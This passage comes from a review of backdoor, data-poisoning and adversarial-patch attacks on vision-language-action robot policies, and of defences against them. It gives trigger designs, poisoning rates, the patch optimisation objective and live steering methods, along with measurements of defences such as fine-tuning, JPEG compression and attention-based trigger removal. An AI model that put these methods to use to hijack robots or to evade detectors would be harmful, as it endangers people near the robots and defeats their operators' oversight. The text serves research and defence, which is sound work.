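BackdoorVLA, the backdoor that Li and colleagues developed for AttackVLA, replaces the robot's whole task. In 4% of the demonstrations, they added a trigger, consisting of an object in the scene and a phrase in the instruction, and substituted a different action sequence. They counted the attack as successful only if the robot reproduced that sequence when the trigger was present. Across the three models, it succeeded 81.5% of the time on Object and 75.2% on Spatial, but 48.9% on Goal and 28.1% on Long.

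Li and colleagues argue that backdoors suit this goal better than test-time attacks because training can teach a robot actions "beyond its original capabilities". Their simulated tests do not show this, because the target sequences came from the benchmark's demonstrations, which the models were already learning to imitate.

Sparse Poison, the attack by Huang and colleagues, works about as well on π0.5 as on π0. With 1% of the data poisoned, it made π0.5 complete the attacker's task in 80.3% of attempts. BackdoorVLA, one of the two earlier methods they retested, reached 16.6%. The low poisoning rate may explain much of BackdoorVLA's low score. It averaged 61.1% on OpenVLA in AttackVLA's test with 2% poisoning, but 10.6% in the retest with 1%.

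A patch can also make a frozen policy do a different task. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked VLAs that write out an intermediate plan, such as a box around the object to pick up, before acting. They optimised a patch to make the model write a plan for the attacker's task and then follow it. Across three models in simulation, the robot completed the attacker's task 52.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% when the patch was optimised only on the actions.

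The attack succeeded most often on GraspVLA (75.8%), which relies heavily on its plan. When Huang, Zhu and colleagues gave GraspVLA an instruction for one task and a plan for another, it completed the planned task 94.2% of the time and never completed the instructed one. The plan had less influence on MolmoAct and InstructVLA, where the attack succeeded 48.1% and 33.7% of the time.

*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACO, an attack that can redirect VLAs, including flow-matching models, whether or not they write out a plan. The researchers point out that once a patch optimised on recordings of the target task changes the robot's movements, the robot reaches positions that are not in the recordings, where the recorded actions may no longer be the right ones. In one example, three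 other perturbations matched the recorded actions more closely than TRACO's did, but only TRACO's made the robot complete the attacker's task.

TRACO runs the policy with the current perturbation and records where the robot goes. It then gives the same policy clean images from some of those positions, along with the attacker's instruction. It adjusts the perturbation so that the policy produces the resulting actions when given the user's original instruction. TRACO repeats these steps as the robot's path changes.

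For flow-matching policies, TRACO compares the velocities under the two instructions at the same flow times. Varying those flow times would show whether a test-time attack with a chosen goal needs a narrow or a wide attack window.

### Live steering

TAKO, an attack by Yin and colleagues, lets a person control a frozen policy. The attacker prepares one patch each for forward, backward, left and right, and uses a keyboard to switch between them in the camera stream. Releasing the key removes the patch, and the policy behaves normally again from the next action chunk.

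For each patch $p$, Yin and colleagues chose an axis of movement $d$ and a sign $\sigma$, which is +1 or −1. They then optimised the patch to increase the average movement in that direction over a chunk of $H$ actions:

$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_o\left[\frac{\sigma}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat a_{t,d}(o,p)\right]$$

Here $\hat a_{t,d}$ is the movement along the chosen axis in action $t$. Averaging over observations $o$ makes the patch reusable in different scenes. Each patch covered a quarter of the image and could change a pixel by at most about a quarter of its range.

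They tested TAKO on four tasks:

- **PushT:** a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block to a fixed position.
- **DeliverDrone:** a simulated drone carries a package to a landing pad.
- **SimNav:** an agent moves through a simulated home, seeing it from a first-person view.
- **RealNav:** a real wheeled robot drives along an indoor corridor.

For each task, they trained policies with three sampling methods: DDPM, DDIM and flow matching. DDPM is the standard diffusion sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step. DDIM is a faster version that they ran without added noise. The table shows how often a patch shifted the predicted movement in the intended direction, averaged over the four directions.

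| Sampling method | PushT | DeliverDrone | SimNav | RealNav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 98.5% | 99.5% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| DDIM | 99.0% | 99.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |
| Flow matching | 99.2% | 100% | 70.3% | 97.3% |

A patch with random effects would score about 50%, so the patches for SimNav gave only rough control. The score also doesn't reflect how far the movement shifts. On PushT, a patch covering 2.8% of the image had the right effect 79% of the time, but the shift was too small for a person to steer with.

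Four researchers then used the patches to steer each robot to a target that only they could see. They succeeded in all 40 trials on every task, even SimNav, because they could watch the robot and switch patches whenever it went the wrong way. In a separate PushT test, keeping one patch on made the agent drift steadily off course, while switching patches kept the drift low. Yin and colleagues report takeovers by task without separating them by sampling method, so their success "in every evaluated setting" covers the four tasks but not necessarily all twelve combinations in the table.

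In a test on PushT, Yin and colleagues varied the number of DDIM steps used when optimising a patch, always applying the loss to the finished action. With one step, the patch had the right effect 78% of the time and shifted the movement by 52 pixels. With three steps, these figures rose to 97% and 140 pixels, and using up to 20 steps improved them only slightly. DRIFT, by contrast, worked best with a loss on the first step alone. The results are compatible because a single DDIM step may approximate the PushT policy's finished action poorly, whereas π0 performs almost as well with one step as with ten.

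### Why matching a target policy failed

Yin and colleagues compared TAKO with a more conventional method, target-policy matching. For this method, they moved the goal in the scene, recorded the frozen policy's actions, and optimised a patch to make the policy produce those actions in the original scene. The method failed in all 160 trials.

On PushT, the four patches could not produce different directions because their target actions were almost identical. The policy had learned from demonstrations with a single fixed goal. When the goal was moved, the policy never completed the task, and its actions were nearly the same whichever way the goal had moved. The method also fixed the target actions in advance, so they became less suitable as the robot moved. TAKO avoids both problems because it needs only a push in the right direction, and the operator corrects the errors.

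The first problem comes from a policy that can pursue only one goal. If a VLA follows instructions, the attacker can see how it would perform a different task, and both TRAP and TRACO get their targets from such a model. Yin and colleagues therefore overstate the failure when they call it "a fundamental incompatibility" between target-policy matching and the attacker's goal. The second problem still applies to VLAs, and TRACO addresses it by updating the target actions as the robot's path changes.

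### What works on a real robot?

The table lists results on real robots for attacks that aim at different degrees of control.

| Attack | Physically present | Inserted digitally | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMA | Printed patch | Nothing | The task failed in 42.5% of trials |
| DropVLA | Small cube | Nothing | The forced action succeeded in 20% of trials |
| BackdoorVLA | Small cube | A phrase in the instruction | The robot performed the chosen sequence in 50% of trials |
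| TRAP, patch uncovered | Printed patch on the table | Nothing | The robot completed the attacker's task in 5 of 15 trials |
| TRAP, objects on the patch | Printed patch used as a tablecloth | Nothing | The robot completed the attacker's task in 19 of 50 trials, or 17 of 50 with a disguised patch |
| TAKO | No patch | All the patches | The operators reached their target in 40 of 40 trials |

AttackVLA reports the results for both TMA and BackdoorVLA. TMA's 42.5% success rate is weak evidence because Li and colleagues counted every failed task as a successful attack. Their BackdoorVLA models completed only 60% of tasks without a trigger, so if the unpoisoned model performed similarly, about 40% of tasks would have failed without a patch. BackdoorVLA's 50% is more impressive because the robot performed the attacker's sequence nearly as often as it completed its normal tasks.

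AttackVLA and DropVLA both report a 20% success rate for the forced gripper opening, with the same robot, model and tasks. The papers share several authors and probably describe the same trials, so the two figures should not count as independent evidence. The industrial-arm trials showed that a physical trigger can be more reliable than this.

In TRAP's trials, the user asked for a carrot and the attacker wanted the robot to pick up a knife. When the patch was uncovered, it changed the model's plan at least once in 13 of the 15 trials, but the robot picked up the knife in only five. To succeed, the attack therefore often has to keep working throughout the task.

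TAKO achieved its perfect score on a real robot and camera, but software added the patches to the images before the policy received them. The result shows that such patches can steer a robot during real driving and in changing light, but not that a printed patch would work.

### Costs to the attacker

A backdoor attacker usually has to choose the goal during training. For the real arm, Li and colleagues trained a separate BackdoorVLA model for each of two target tasks. But once a victim installs the model, the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, so nobody needs to watch the robot or break into its computer. An attacker who controls the trigger can also choose when the backdoor activates, as in DropVLA.

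With TAKO, the operator can choose a new destination at any moment. Preparing each patch takes only about ten minutes on one graphics processor, but it requires the policy's weights. During the attack, the attacker needs continuous control of the camera stream and a person to watch the robot and switch patches.

Someone with that much access may have an easier way to control the robot. In RealNav, the policy ran on a separate computer connected to the robot by a wireless link. An intruder on that link might be able to send driving commands directly, without patches. TAKO is a greater concern where an attacker can reach the camera stream but not the robot's controls.

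TRAP and TRACO also optimise each perturbation for one target task, so fixed goals are not unique to backdoors. A backdoor can also have more than one goal. Xu, Li and colleagues suggest training a policy to associate several triggers with different actions, which could let an attacker choose among them live without controlling the camera stream.

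## Which defences work against each attack?

A defender can vet a model before installing it, change the model, clean the camera image, or check what the robot does. FlowHijack puts a backdoor in the model's weights, while DRIFT alters the camera image, so a defence that works against one may not work against the other.

| Where the defence acts | FlowHijack | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting data and weights | Can stop it, because the attacker changes the weights before installation | Cannot, because the weights are genuine |
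| Repairing the model | Can weaken the hidden response | Can help only by making the model less sensitive to patches |
| Cleaning the image | Works if it removes the trigger object | Works if it removes or blurs the patch |
| Watching the actions | Works if the malicious action looks abnormal | Works if the disturbed action looks abnormal |

### Vetting data and weights

The simplest check on a downloaded model is a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It can expose tampering after release but not FlowHijack, because the attacker publishes the model and the checksum matches the backdoored file. FlipVLA flips 68 bits in the model's weights, which is a reason to repeat the check on the weights in the robot's memory after deployment.

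Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find the backdoor, because FlowHijack only slightly lowers the policy's success rate when the trigger is absent. A tester would have to produce the trigger by chance, for example by turning a cup over.

An and colleagues argue that analysing the velocity field would not easily reveal the backdoor either, because the field changes little above $\tau=0.4$, but they did not try it. A more basic difficulty is that the defender does not know which images activate the backdoor, and the field may look normal on all the others.

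### Repairing the model

Users often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own clean data, which might overwrite a backdoor. An and colleagues tested this defence against FlowHijack. They probably used the fixed-pose attack with an object-state trigger, because its figures match their starting figures. All results are percentages.

| Steps of clean fine-tuning | Goal: clean success | Goal: ASR | Spatial: clean success | Spatial: ASR |
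|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0 | 100 | 95.8 | 73.3 |
| 1,000 | 94.3 | 100 | 95.6 | 72.8 |
| 3,000 | 94.3 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 64.7 |
| 5,000 | 94.5 | 69.8 | 96.2 | 58.2 |
| 10,000 | 94.7 | 67.7 | 96.1 | 55.6 |

Most of the decline in attack success rate (ASR) came in the first 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning. The next 5,000 lowered it by only two or three points, so training for longer might not remove the backdoor. An and colleagues suggest that the backdoor occupies parts of the weights that clean fine-tuning hardly changes. Another likely reason is that the clean data contain no images with the trigger, so the network gets no examples of what it should do when the trigger is present. The model also already performs the clean tasks well, which leaves little error for training to correct.

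Whether a backdoor survives clean fine-tuning also depends on where it is in the model. In INFUSE, Zhou and colleagues put backdoors in different parts of OpenVLA and then fine-tuned each model on clean data. The attack success rate was then 95.3% for backdoors in only the parts that fine-tuning barely changes, 42.2% for backdoors in the whole model, and 10.8% for backdoors in only the parts that change most. FlowHijack trains adapters in both the vision-language model and the action expert, so it most resembles the whole-model case.

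A defender can also reset suspicious parts of the weights, but published results disagree on how well this works. Zhou and colleagues reset up to 20% of the model's modules, and INFUSE's ASR fell only to 90.4%. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, reset the same proportion and got an average ASR of 60.1%, ranging from 20.9% on Spatial to 98.9% on Goal. Resetting modules had almost no effect on BadVLA. Fu and colleagues also tried fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the model, but it ruined normal performance.

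None of these repairs addresses DRIFT, which works without a hidden response in the weights. Xu, Koh and colleagues instead propose fine-tuning the image encoder to withstand adversarial patches. They report that this mitigates such attacks, but warn that a patch sometimes covers an important object during training, which could make the encoder worse. The method might help against DRIFT, whose patch also acts through the encoded image, but Tae and Lee did not test it.

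### Compressing the image

Tae and Lee tested only one defence, JPEG compression. They compressed the images before passing them to π0, using five quality settings from 95 down to 10, and ran 100 episodes per suite at each setting.

At a compression quality of 75 or higher, DRIFT still had an ASR of 75–100% on Spatial and Object, and 38–94% on Goal. At about 50–60 or lower, ASR on these three suites fell to 0–12%. On Long it levelled off at 16–21%, even at the lowest quality. Some of the remaining successes on Long may come from the patch blocking the view, since a patch of random colours had an ASR of 8.8% there without compression.

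Compression may also reduce clean success. With compression, clean success ranged from 71% to 100% across the settings, whereas π0's lowest score without it was 87%, on the Long suite. DRIFT's ASR formula compares success with and without the patch at the same compression quality, so it excludes failures caused by compression itself.

Tae and Lee then tried an adaptive attack, which accounts for the defence by including compression when optimising the patch. At a compression quality of 50, this raised the attack success rate from 2% to 28.7%. Compression still blocked most of the attack, but they tried only one adaptive attack, and a better one might succeed more often.

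An and colleagues say FlowHijack was highly robust to JPEG compression and random noise in preliminary tests, but they give no figures. Results for other backdoors make the claim plausible. With a blue mug as the trigger, INFUSE still had an ASR of 87.5% at a JPEG quality of 20, a level at which DRIFT mostly fails. Fu and colleagues report that INFUSE and BadVLA both kept an ASR of 100% at that quality.

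### Why an object survives compression

JPEG divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine variations in brightness and colour. It then rounds the strength of each variation, usually more roughly for the fine ones. If it rounds to the nearest 40, a strong variation of 310 becomes 320 and a weak one of 15 becomes zero.

An upside-down cup covers many pixels, and its outline and main colours mostly survive the loss of fine detail, so a network can still recognise it. The trigger also appears in many scenes during training, which encourages the network to respond to it despite small changes. FlowHijack's cup, for example, still worked as a trigger at half and double its original size.

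DRIFT's optimiser instead sets each pixel's colour individually, and the pixels' combined effect can depend on detail that compression removes. Tae and Lee's tests of patch strength also showed that the attack weakens sharply when its colours have less room to vary. However, the object's lack of fine detail may matter more than its meaning. A meaningless plain white block should survive compression just as well as a cup because it has almost no fine detail to lose.

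### Finding and removing the trigger

If compression leaves the trigger recognisable, a defender can try to locate it and paint over it. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind called Bera, which uses visual tokens, the lists of numbers a vision model uses to represent small squares of an image. Li, Fu and colleagues found that a trigger hardly changes the model's attention in the early layers but draws it away from the objects in the task in the deeper layers.

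Bera first records the visual tokens from episodes in which the robot succeeded, and calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they normally vary. It then scores each new token $b$ by its distance from normal:

$$s=(b-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(b-\mu)$$

If a single number normally averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 11 scores $(6/2)^2=9$. Bera flags tokens that have high scores and also receive unusually strong attention in the middle and deep layers. It masks the matching squares of the image, and a separate network fills them in from their surroundings. The policy then acts on the repaired image without any change to its weights.

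Li, Fu and colleagues tested Bera on real robots running OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a model for grasping with robot hands. The trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the view. Across four tasks with 30 trials each, Bera lowered the attack success rate from 90–97% to 3–13%, and clean success fell by at most one trial in 30. On DexGraspVLA with Bera, the robot completed its proper task in 74.17% of trials with the trigger, compared with 34.17% for the best earlier defence.

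A red bottle cap that suited the scene was harder to remove than the checkerboard. FlowHijack's triggers may also be hard to remove, because they are ordinary objects chosen to fit the scene.

Fu and colleagues' defence, TrustVLA, also tests whether the suspicious region is causing the problem. It calculates an anomaly score from the model's internal uncertainty about each part of the image, using only clean episodes to decide what is normal. If the score is too high, TrustVLA temporarily hides small regions that receive more attention in the later layers. It paints over a region only if hiding it brings the score back to normal, and otherwise reports that it cannot make the image safe.

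On OpenVLA, TrustVLA reduced BadVLA's average ASR from 100% to 7.0% and INFUSE's to 2.2%, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean episodes for either attack. On π0.5, it reduced BadVLA's ASR from more than 99% to between 0.4% on Spatial and 24.1% on Long. Fu and colleagues also tested the defence on a real arm running π0.5, using a purple block as the trigger. With the trigger present, the robot completed 1 of 30 trials in each of two tasks without the defence, and 15 and 24 with it. Without the trigger, it completed 17 and 28.

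These π0.5 results show that the approach can work on a flow-matching policy, but not that it would stop FlowHijack. BadVLA deliberately changes the features of triggered images, which gives TrustVLA a change to detect. FlowHijack trains the velocity directly, so its triggered features may look more normal. Fu and colleagues also exclude attackers who adapt to the defence and triggers that it cannot separate from the objects in the task.

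DRIFT's patch might be easier to find, since it drew so much of π0's attention in Tae and Lee's example. But in its standard form TrustVLA hides at most about 6% of the image, less than the 8% of the wrist view that the patch for π0.5 covers. A defender could raise that limit, but the repair would also have to redraw the part of the gripper under the patch. *RECLAIM* (2026) describes a defence designed for adversarial patches, which uses the policy's attention to choose how to clean the image. It checks that the cleaning suppresses the suspicious region and leaves the rest of the scene consistent.

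Cleaning the image cannot remove a trigger that is not in it. State Backdoor, for example, uses the arm's starting posture.

### A trial on industrial arms

Zhang and colleagues compared image cleaning and fine-tuning as defences on the two backdoored industrial arms described earlier, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. In one task the robot sorted grey and black screws into two containers, and in the other it put workshop items on a tray. With no defence, the physical triggers worked in 8 to 10 of 10 trials for each combination of arm and task.

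Zhang and colleagues' defence uses clean demonstrations to learn which parts of the image show the task, and leaves those parts unchanged. It searches the rest of the image for regions that attract the policy's attention and cleans them before the policy acts. They tested it only on the sorting task, with the trigger in view.

| Defence | Malicious action occurred | Robot completed the task |
|---|---|---|
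| Fine-tuning, 2% setting | 4 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| Fine-tuning, 4% setting | 4 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| Fine-tuning, 8% setting | 3 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| Cleaning regions outside the task | 1 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |

The last row is puzzling because the robot completed all five runs even though the malicious action was to drop a screw. It may have recovered from one drop, or the two counts may come from different runs. With only five runs, five successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, although the contrast with no successes after fine-tuning is unlikely to be due to chance.

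The defence added little delay. Using a desktop graphics card, the robot completed 32 cycles in ten minutes with the defence and 31 without it. Using a small onboard computer, the robot completed 29 with the defence and 32 without it.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the trigger lies outside the task area, but acknowledge that an attacker could put it on a task object or on the arm. FlowHijack's background items fit this assumption, as would a cup not used in the task. DRIFT's patch violates it because the patch sits on the gripper, which the defence would probably protect as part of the task.

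### Watching the robot's actions

A defence that checks the robot's movements can be used whether an error came from the weights or the image. An and colleagues tried one against FlowHijack on the Goal tasks. It rejects a movement if the gripper would finish too far from the target location.

| Largest distance allowed | ASR, fixed pose | ASR, small offset |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% |
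| 1.0 m | 82.2% | 91.1% |
| 0.5 m | 51.1% | 86.7% |
| 0.1 m | 17.8% | 82.2% |

The filter hardly affected clean success. At the strictest setting, it caught most of the fixed-pose attacks, but the offset attack usually passes because it leaves the gripper within 10 cm of the target, which is still too far away to complete the task.

When the filter rejects a movement, the task remains undone, so a lower attack success rate (ASR) does not mean that the robot succeeded. The filter also needs the right location in advance, which is easy to provide on an assembly line but difficult for a home robot that takes new instructions.

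A similar monitor might catch DRIFT's phantom grasps by flagging a gripper that closes on nothing. Nobody appears to have tested this, and an attacker who knew about the monitor could look for a patch that causes a less obvious failure.

Limits on speed or force are less useful when the malicious action is a normal movement made at the wrong time or place. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of smoothly dropping a part, inserting a battery the wrong way round and placing an object in the wrong container.

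Some backdoors, which Syeda and Elmahallawy call suppression-aware, are harder to detect because another condition can switch them off. An inspector who presents the physical trigger may see normal behaviour if the suppressing condition also holds. On SmolVLA, an outlier detector flagged 96–98% of State Backdoor's triggered actions but only 1–18% of those from two suppression-aware attacks.

Suppression may not be the main reason for that drop. The new attacks' actions were also 10 to 14 times closer to normal, which makes them harder for an outlier detector to flag. A third attack by Syeda and Elmahallawy had no suppression, yet the detector flagged it only 11% of the time on the dataset where its actions stayed close to normal, compared with 76% on the other. Two other tests still caught the suppression-aware attacks on SmolVLA. One compared the overall distribution of actions, and the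 other repeated the same triggered input to see whether the malicious response returned.

### Which attack lasts longer?

A backdoor can pass from a base model into the models that users build from it. On π0.5, INFUSE still had an average attack success rate of 85.9% after clean fine-tuning, compared with 45.2% for BadVLA. On a real Franka arm running a version of OpenVLA, the figures were 79.8% and 36.6%, although even the unpoisoned model completed only 29.3% of those tasks. Removing the trigger object stops the malicious behaviour temporarily, but the backdoor remains until the operator replaces or repairs the weights.

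The DRIFT attack ends when someone peels off the adversarial patch. Updating the model might also disable the patch, since patches made for either π0 or π0.5 transfer poorly to the other, but this evidence is indirect and a small update may not be enough.

Fine-tuning barely changes OpenVLA's vision and language parts, and DRIFT's patch appears to work through the same parts of π0. If fine-tuning changes those parts of π0 equally little, a patch made for a public model might still work on a user's fine-tuned copy. Running an existing patch on several fine-tuned copies of the same model would test this. Even if the patch failed, an attacker with access to the new weights could make another.

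### Protecting the first denoising steps

Tae and Lee call for defences that protect the earliest denoising steps, but they did not build one. None of the defences described above acts on particular steps.

Protecting only the first step would probably not be enough, because patches optimised against any one of the next five steps also worked. Cleaning the image before π0 encodes it would protect every step.

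The first step might be more useful for detecting an attack. A defender could hide part of the image, recalculate the first velocity and see how much it changes. A large change from hiding something irrelevant to the task would be suspicious. Both attacks should alter this velocity, since DRIFT's loss maximises the change and FlowHijack's attack window includes $\tau=0$. But hiding the bowl the robot is supposed to pick up would also change the velocity, so the defender would need to know which objects belong to the task.

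FlowHijack's offset attack would be the hardest to catch this way, because it changes an ideal policy's velocity least at the first step. DRIFT and the fixed-pose attack should usually change the velocity much more at that step.
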